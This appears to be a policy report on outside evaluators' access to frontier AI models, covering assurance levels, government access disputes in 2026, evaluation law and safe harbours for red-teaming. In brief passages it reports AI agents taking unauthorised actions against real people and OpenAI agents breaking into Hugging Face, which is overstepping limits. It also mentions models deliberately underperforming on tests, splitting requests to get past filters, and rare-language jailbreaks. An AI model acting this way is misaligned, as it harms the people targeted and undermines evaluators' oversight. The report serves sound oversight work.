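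She can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to detect when a model is deliberately underperforming. If the probe detects this during a failed attack on the test network, she should not count the failure as evidence that the model can't carry out the attack. Probes can be wrong, though. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled up the most thorough ones.

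Access to the filters helps an evaluator work out why an attack succeeded. The thief in the earlier benefits-agency example split his request into harmless-looking pieces. An evaluator without access to the filter could see that this worked. If she had the filter's scores, she could also check whether each piece had fallen just below the threshold, and whether a filter that read the whole conversation would have stopped him. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes this kind of access, including several versions of their filters, design details and known weaknesses.

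### Documents and interviews

Tests of a model can't show who inside the company can use it without filters. For that, an investigator needs internal documents and conversations with staff, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Training records may show whether the developer removed attack code from the data. Internal test results show what the company already knew, and interviews can reveal whether staff follow the release checklist when a deadline is close.

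Brundage and colleagues explain how a sound test of one model can still mislead people about its developer. The developer may have internal versions with wider permissions than the public product, or may give a customer a version with different guardrails. It may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

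The full answer to the network question might therefore be that the public product would help an attacker only a little, but an internal version available to hundreds of employees would help a lot. An investigator can't establish what that version can do from documents alone, and the company chooses which documents to hand over unless the investigator has the authority to demand others.

More access helps little if evaluators don't have time to use it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got a week at most. They say evaluators with less than about three weeks usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Twelve consecutive runs at GPT-6 Astra's median pace on Zero Energy would take about three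 weeks. Evaluators can do the runs in parallel, but they need spare days in case they then find a mistake such as AISI's misconfigured router.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. An auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

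| | Evidence required | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months of black-box access to several versions, with reasoning text and removable filters; company statements and some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
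| AAL-2: moderate | Months of grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Years of white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
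| AAL-4: very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; tamper-evident records; hardware inspection; unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might say that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could also say that the company had not secretly trained another large, untested model. AAL-4 is for parties that expect each other to cheat, such as the United States and China under a future agreement on AI.

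In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. Some of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which might gain from more demand for audits, but the scale also shows how little a typical outside test can establish, including tests by these evaluators.

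### Developers' objections and safer ways to give access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who copies a model's weights can use it without any filters. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Auditors who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and a leaked report on how to defeat a filter would help attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use an unprotected model to carry out an attack.

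Honest evaluators can also cause harm. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. That is a fair point about know-how, but each additional person with access to the weights still gives a thief another target.

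One technical solution is remote analysis, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator sends her tests to run there. She can first develop them on a mock model. Remote analysis saves travel, but the developer has to build and secure the connection, and must refuse some requests for internal numbers that would let her reconstruct the weights. Disputes over those refusals can take up days of a short test. She can probably publish more freely than with other methods, because she never holds the most sensitive material. But if the developer can watch her tests, it can prepare its next model for them.

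A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, can keep the model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests secret from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties must be online at the same time, and that such privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

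Alternatively, the evaluator can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. International nuclear inspectors already work on site, and their agency employs more than 300 of them, according to Casper and colleagues. In a secure room, the evaluator can examine the model freely, but the developer has to pay for the room and for staff to supervise her, and she has to travel there and pass security checks. If she can take out only what the developer approves, the developer also controls what she can publish. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer for longer, may face the same restriction.

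With staged disclosure, the developer shows the most sensitive material to only a few people. Companies planning a merger similarly use "clean teams", who can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. After an AI audit, the company's board and sometimes a regulator can receive the full report, while the public gets a redacted version. This needs little new equipment, but lawyers and security staff have to agree on who sees what, and redacting the report delays publication.

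As with classified tests, most readers then have to take the conclusions on trust. The public version should at least state whether the safeguards were on, what access the evaluator had, and how long the evaluator had it, because "no serious risk found" is much weaker evidence after a week with a customer account than after six months with the weights.

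## Who decides whether outside researchers get access?

The developer of a closed model decides who gets access, unless a law or the developer's own government overrules it. Britain's AISI has no legal right to see any model, so in the autumn of 2026 it depended on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington that it could not appeal.

### Britain's access in September and October 2026

In April, AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Tech Policy Press noted that AISI published its results within six days of Anthropic's announcement.

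On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that more restrictions of this kind may follow. But by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

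Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That claim may be too strong, because Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that a committee of MPs was already concerned about press reports that the institute could not get some developers' models.

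That month the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, according to The Indian Express. De Zoete also wrote, in a passage quoted by Mint, that AISI could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". For example, it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

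On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But neither company had answered questions when the article appeared, and the request does not prove that either of them withheld a model.

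On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeated a Telegraph story that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it.

Only part of this sequence has official confirmation. The institute confirmed that it did not have Mythos 5.1, and the minister confirmed that testing was under way in October. The account of the White House request comes from an unnamed American official who spoke to Politico and an unnamed British official who confirmed the story to Bloomberg, as Business Standard reported. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The request probably happened, since officials from both governments gave the same account.

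The evidence that access returned in full is weaker. The only model Narayan named belongs to Google, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement could be true even if AISI still lacked Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers also never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything else. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access is close to the time between Politico's story and Narayan's speech, so it may measure the time between those two events rather than the length of the interruption.

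### Why Washington asked and why London worried

The American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The White House had done this with every new frontier model, the official said, adding that "they're American companies". A sensible argument for this is that if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a government that sees it first can repair its own networks first.

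The request also fits President Trump's executive order of 2 June. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the order's voluntary framework, under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any licensing or approval requirement, so a developer could refuse. But Anthropic had received an export-control directive in June and might not have wanted to antagonise the administration.

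Even a short delay can matter for AISI. If the American review takes 30 days and the developer releases the model when it ends, a British test starts too late for the developer to fix a fault before release.

British officials also feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist, according to TNW's account of the Financial Times story. Politico's story was awkwardly timed, appearing in the week when Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations promoting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and AISI as a leader in testing it. The government publicly played the matter down. Narayan later admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

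Foreign governments that wait for an American review also need to know who conducts it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked officials at the American testing centre to report to it informally. The centre, formerly CAISI and by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is supposed to be independent. This Associated Press story also relies on unnamed sources. If they are right, political staff may learn a test result, and perhaps try to influence its use, before any ally sees the model.

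### Access by agreement

AISI and private evaluators get access to models through voluntary agreements. AI companies made their most ambitious promises of access in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said it would host embedded evaluators and give them continuing access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised such evaluators "employee-like access".

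On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to do this work. Their terms differ a great deal. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce will have access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will have "deep access", a term that nobody has defined publicly.

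These details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

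Other researchers made similar complaints in an NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who wants to report a danger without her manager knowing will probably not approach them.

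OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can ask the company for a statement about what they have learned informally.

Apollo's four months are a real improvement on what outsiders had before. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered worse than human researchers'. OpenAI still chose the assessors, however, and can refuse their requests. The arrangement works as long as the company wants to know what the assessors find, but they have little recourse if it doesn't.

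*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American research institute Brookings, asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Each embedded team could partly address this by publishing the terms of its access and a list of what it asked for and didn't get. Readers could then tell whether "we found no serious problem" covers the whole company or a few approved documents.

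The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is another voluntary arrangement, and no court can enforce it. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor may examine a company more deeply than a product tester does, but the accord gives no one, including the auditor, a legal right to see anything.

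The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside evaluators the companies select. "Entirely" is an exaggeration, because OpenAI did not select AISI in the way it selected Apollo, but a company can turn AISI away. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators so that companies would no longer choose their own.

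Somebody would still have to decide whom to accredit, and this is already a political dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long interested in catastrophic risks from AI. An administration that shared this hostility could exclude some of the most experienced testers even if no company objected to them.

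### Access by law

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, enforceable since August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, test models and order changes. These powers apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the Union as a whole, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can require access through the customer interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

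These articles of the Act probably don't cover a model that nobody places on the EU market. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission might have had no more right to see it than AISI did. The powers also belong to the Commission, not to ENISA, which began testing a Mythos model only in September, about five months after Anthropic announced the first one.

Britain has taken longer to legislate. In January 2025 the government agreed that AI needed its own law and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Instead, on 19 October 2026, it tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services. Telecompaper's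 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's modest aim of learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. In her view, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and punish those that refuse. The bill would cover a developer as a critical supplier. If an electricity company used a frontier model to run part of its network, for example, the bill could cover both the model and its developer, even if the developer had no office in Britain.

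Smith objects that the government introduced such a large power at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had about a day to examine it. She also fears that regulation will slow Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Her complaint about scrutiny seems fair, but the figures are less persuasive against this clause. Britain had no frontier AI law when those delays occurred, so something else must explain the UK's 7%.

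Some peers wanted to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* lists three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI itself and one from Lord Birt to create a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator.

In the United States, the American AI Security Act would make government review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Before first releasing a model or substantially changing it, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to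 follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

### Private verifiers

Lawmakers can also require or encourage developers to use a private verifier, much as company law requires firms to hire a financial auditor. The state then needs fewer specialists of its own, and one verifier can gain experience across several developers. But the verifier has a commercial reason to please the company that pays it.

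Illinois SB 315 makes private verification mandatory. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, left the choice to developers but offered them an incentive. The state's Attorney General would license private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer that obtained a certificate would have some legal protection if someone later sued over harm the model had caused. Each certifying body would report to the Attorney General and the legislature every year.

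The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 required auditors to register with the state and barred them from some audits in which they had a conflict of interest. These rules would help a regulator notice an auditor who passes everyone, but the bill did not itself order any developer to open its systems.

All of these schemes require the developer to satisfy the verifier, but they give nobody else access, including university researchers. The public might learn only that a model has a certificate, with no way to find out which tests the verifier ran or which ones the model nearly failed.

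### What the Commons committee found

MPs also had difficulty getting information. In a letter on 7 September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to AISI that it had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members were away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

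AISI appeared before the committee on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees testified first about why they had left. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to that evidence (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

In *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's protections. Two of them are that there is no legal power to obtain access to a model and that developers' safety claims lack independent verification. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor the disclosure of incidents.

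The developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL's summary, the evidence showed that each company uses its own safety thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them. One company could therefore call a model safe when another would hold it back, and both would be truthful by their own standards. The committee also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access.

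The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would require developers of designated high-risk systems to provide evidence for their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A significant change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, making it harder for developers to rely on test results from an earlier version.

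The government normally has two months to answer a report like this, which would put its reply in mid-January 2027. A September report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had the same two-month deadline (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). That committee had also asked for a new oversight body to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

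Burnham gave some indication of the government's position on 30 November, when he told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. But 10 Downing Street described an offer of AISI's expertise that companies can decline. Some of the industry may accept more than a voluntary offer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators among his principles for AI legislation in a November essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

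### Does compulsion help?

A legal right to test every model sold in Britain would have entitled AISI to test Claude Opus 5.5, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not sell there. Developers can also avoid a country's testing requirement by not selling there, and Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

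Conflicting orders would be harder still. Suppose British law required Anthropic to hand over a model and the US Commerce Secretary prohibited its export. The company would almost certainly obey the US government, which can do it far more damage. The British order would then lead to a legal dispute, and the model would go untested. Legal compulsion works best against a company that is merely reluctant, and it may rarely have to be used there, since a developer that knows it would lose has less reason to refuse.

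The schemes also differ in whom they let in.

| | Who has to give access | What they have to provide | Who sees it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 | Companies placing general-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, then the model itself if necessary | The Commission and experts it appoints | In force |
| UK cyber bill clause, as Smith reads it | Developers that count as critical suppliers | Inspections and test results | The government | Tabled October 2026 |
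| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered foundation models | The model and information on training, tests and deployment | The NSA and designated officials | Introduced November 2026 |
| Commons committee's proposal | Developers of designated high-risk systems | Evidence for safety claims and meaningful access | Independent evaluators and a new regulator | Recommended November 2026 |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Developers that seek a certificate | Proof that they meet the certifier's standards | The certifier, which reports to the state | Introduced 2025 |

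Suppose a university team wants to test whether a frontier model would help an unskilled thief break into a benefits agency. None of the schemes gives the team a right to test the model before release or without its safeguards. The Commission could appoint the team's members as experts, but it would then set the question, and the Act's confidentiality rules would limit what they could publish. Under the American bill, the NSA would do the testing. Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

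Public backing does not guarantee access either. New York has launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million partnership. Yet the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. From January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This will give the scientists more information, but they still won't be able to examine a model before its release.

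The committee's proposal could do better, depending on whom Parliament counts as an independent evaluator. Universities would gain little if the bill covers only accredited audit firms. If it also covers academics who pass a security check, the team could apply to test the model and choose its own question.

The EU already has a law of this second kind for social media. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data held by the largest platforms to study risks to society. The regulator decides who qualifies, and the platform has to supply the data unless it can justify an objection. A frontier model without its safeguards is more dangerous to share than most platform data, so an equivalent for AI would need secure facilities and probably fewer researchers. AISI could help run it. The Tony Blair Institute opposes making AISI a regulator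 but wants it to support third-party assessments of frontier systems.

Until a country adopts something similar, the university team can either ask the developer for access and accept its terms, or work without permission on open-weight models and public products and risk losing its account or facing legal action.

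## What can universities and civil society groups study without a developer's permission?

Outsiders can test AI products on sale, download open-weight models, collect the traces AI systems leave in public, and use European law to get data from large platforms. The university team studying the benefits-agency break-in could get part of its answer from each route, but it may break the developer's rules as soon as it sends a prompt.

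### Public products

The team could buy an ordinary account and ask the model for help with the break-in. Academics have found serious faults this way. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists studies in which outsiders got past safeguards, for example by writing in languages that are rare in training data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that thousands of people are willing to do such testing, and that their backgrounds are more varied than those of the developers' teams.

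A developer can close the account a researcher uses for testing. The artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced other people's work, and in 2024 he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Their examples could show that Midjourney copied images but not how often, because they came from a search for copies rather than a typical sample of its output.

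According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, and it banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. It also added a warning to its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is partly his own version of the dispute.

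### Open-weight models

A research team that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has no account that the developer could suspend. The team can also fine-tune the model, study its internals and keep an unchanged copy so that another laboratory can repeat the work. This freedom helps explain why so much of the outside testing that Longpre and colleagues knew of in 2024 used Meta's Llama models.

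Even a downloaded model comes with a licence. The Llama 2 licence, for example, ended the user's rights if they used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

Results from open-weight models are useful in themselves, since criminals can download the same models and nobody can take them back. They are weaker evidence about closed models. The systems that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network were closed, and nobody could have predicted their success from a weaker open-weight model's failure there.

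### Outputs and incident reports

Outsiders can study misuse that happens in public. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, posts images on the social network X, where outsiders can count them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) cites a count of at least 20,000 sexualised images since 25 December 2025. Such a count shows what people did with a product, which no laboratory test can show. But it covers only what users chose to post, so it leaves out misuse that people keep private, such as using a chatbot to help with theft.

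Outsiders can also study incident reports in public collections such as the AI Incident Database. These reports depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved, which the benefits agency in the earlier example might never do. A rise in reports may mean only that more people are sending them in.

Companies may soon share better records among themselves. In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organisations was drafting SAFE, a confidential channel for reports of AI security incidents and near misses, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance. If the reports stay confidential, universities will gain little from them.

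### Platform data under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform. A newer route, through a national regulator, covers data that the public can't see and came fully into effect only in October 2025. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain that researchers need a legal right to public data because, if a platform blocks automated collection, they can study only as much as they can gather by hand.

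X offered researchers roughly the same data access it sold to any customer for $5,000 a month. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act, including €40 million for failures in giving researchers access to data.

Democracy Reporting International, a civil society group, wanted X's public data to study risks to society before the Hungarian elections. X had turned down its earlier applications, and the Commission found that the company accepted only 4.7% of requests. The group had already lost a case about German elections because the court thought the group had waited too long to ask for an urgent order.

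The group sued again, and on 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to provide the data through its programming interface, without quota limits, until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, point out that the ruling also lets researchers sue in their own country. The ruling gave the group access to data for a study but did not establish any misuse, and few university departments could afford two lawsuits to get that access.

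The Commission's reasoning in the X case may help more people than the ruling. According to *Digital Services Act*, from the German news site Netzpolitik, the Commission considers a delay of more than two months unlawful. The Commission also says that researchers who meet the Act's conditions may scrape public data (collect it automatically) without asking the platform, and that a company's terms of service can't impose a blanket ban on this.

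The Act has also begun to apply to AI products. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his notes on a conference talk, that the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because the Act has no category for AI systems. The team could therefore try to request data about ChatGPT, but it would probably have to go through a regulator because conversations with a chatbot are private.

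That route is slow and barely tested. Even after the regulator approves an application, the company can ask for changes, and the two sides may then go to mediation. The Irish law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* says Ireland's regulator, which is responsible for most of the large platforms, had not yet used this power in 2026. A successful applicant gets data about how people use a product but no right to experiment on the model behind it.

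The data can also be incomplete. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, cites studies in which the interfaces for researchers left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. A team using these interfaces to count AI-generated scams would undercount them, and would need to collect its own sample to know by how much.

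### From a broken rule to a lawsuit

If the team goes ahead with its customer account, asking for help with a break-in probably violates the developer's usage policy, whatever the reason for asking. Violating that policy also breaches the terms of service, the customer's contract with the company. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, add that terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which could cover much ordinary testing.

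The most likely penalty is a ban. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether each ban was fair. They also compared the policies of seven developers and found evidence of an appeals process at only three. A ban can also stop unrelated projects in the same laboratory.

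The developer could then sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a civil claim against someone who gets into a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. A company could argue that a jailbreak does this, although Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the law to attacks on AI models is complicated. OpenAI made a related argument when the New York Times sued it over copyright, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

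Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. If a court treated a model's filters as such a measure, bypassing them could be unlawful even if the researchers copied nothing. Security researchers have asked for an exemption, and others have petitioned for one covering research on bias in generative AI.

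Some violations of both laws are crimes, and a developer's promise not to sue doesn't bind a prosecutor. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration could change this policy. It was also written for people looking for security flaws, so a team studying whether a chatbot produces hate speech may not qualify.

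The AI cases in the paper are suspensions and OpenAI's argument against a newspaper, so uncertainty probably deters researchers more than past lawsuits do. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement of its rules as often lax, but that does little to reassure a university lawyer who has to approve a project in advance.

### Testing for child abuse imagery

A researcher who prompts an image model to see whether it will produce child sexual abuse imagery may commit a crime if it does, even if the researcher's intentions are good. Keeping the image as evidence or sending it to the developer can also be illegal. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only the AI Incident Database's system gave guidance on such cases, though Google directs people to a separate channel for illegal content.

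In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. Authorised testers would not be committing an offence, so a charity could check a model before criminals used it, instead of waiting for the images to appear online. A university team without authorisation would still be breaking the law if it ran the same test.

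### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour protects good-faith researchers from bans, lawsuits or prosecution. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer two voluntarily, one legal and one technical. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's published rules for reporting flaws, and to treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law. The technical one is a promise to try not to penalise their accounts, to offer an appeal if the company does, and to reinstate anyone it has suspended for good-faith research.

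In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems that the rules cover, avoid other people's private data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A thief could seek either protection by calling himself a researcher. The paper has a good answer for the legal promise, which depends on what the person did, judged afterwards. Someone who used a flaw to steal payment records could not show that he had avoided harm and reported the flaw. The technical promise is harder to defend because a developer that leaves a suspicious account open may discover its mistake too late. The paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and answer for any misuse by the people they approve. This would reduce the risk, but researchers without an institution would need somebody to vouch for them.

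In 2024 Meta and Anthropic alone decided what counted as good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed them could not be sure of protection.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the scope was still unclear, according to the paper. In July 2023, leading AI companies had told the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but the Federation of American Scientists found almost a year later that few had done so.

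In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard text called the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. Companies that adopt it commit to treating good-faith AI research as authorised, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They also grant the research a limited exemption from terms of service that would interfere with it, and promise to help if somebody else sues the researcher. The statement applies only to flaws that the researcher reports to the company, and only on that company's own systems. It does not promise to restore suspended accounts, so it covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal but little of the technical half. The text lists no adopters, and it gives researchers no protection until a company adopts it.

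In March 2026, OpenAI also began paying for reports of some safety flaws, including ways to abuse its AI agents, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse*. This is narrower than giving researchers permission to look for any flaw.

All of these protections are company policies, which the companies can withdraw. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a safe harbour to California's lawmakers in 2025, but the recommendation gives researchers no legal protection. Article 40(12) is the closest legal equivalent, since it overrides a platform's terms, though only for public data.

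### Telling everyone who needs to know

If the team finds a jailbreak that works on four developers' products, coordinated disclosure would mean telling all four privately and publishing after they have had time to fix the flaw. Longpre and Appel say many researchers instead tell only one developer or nobody.

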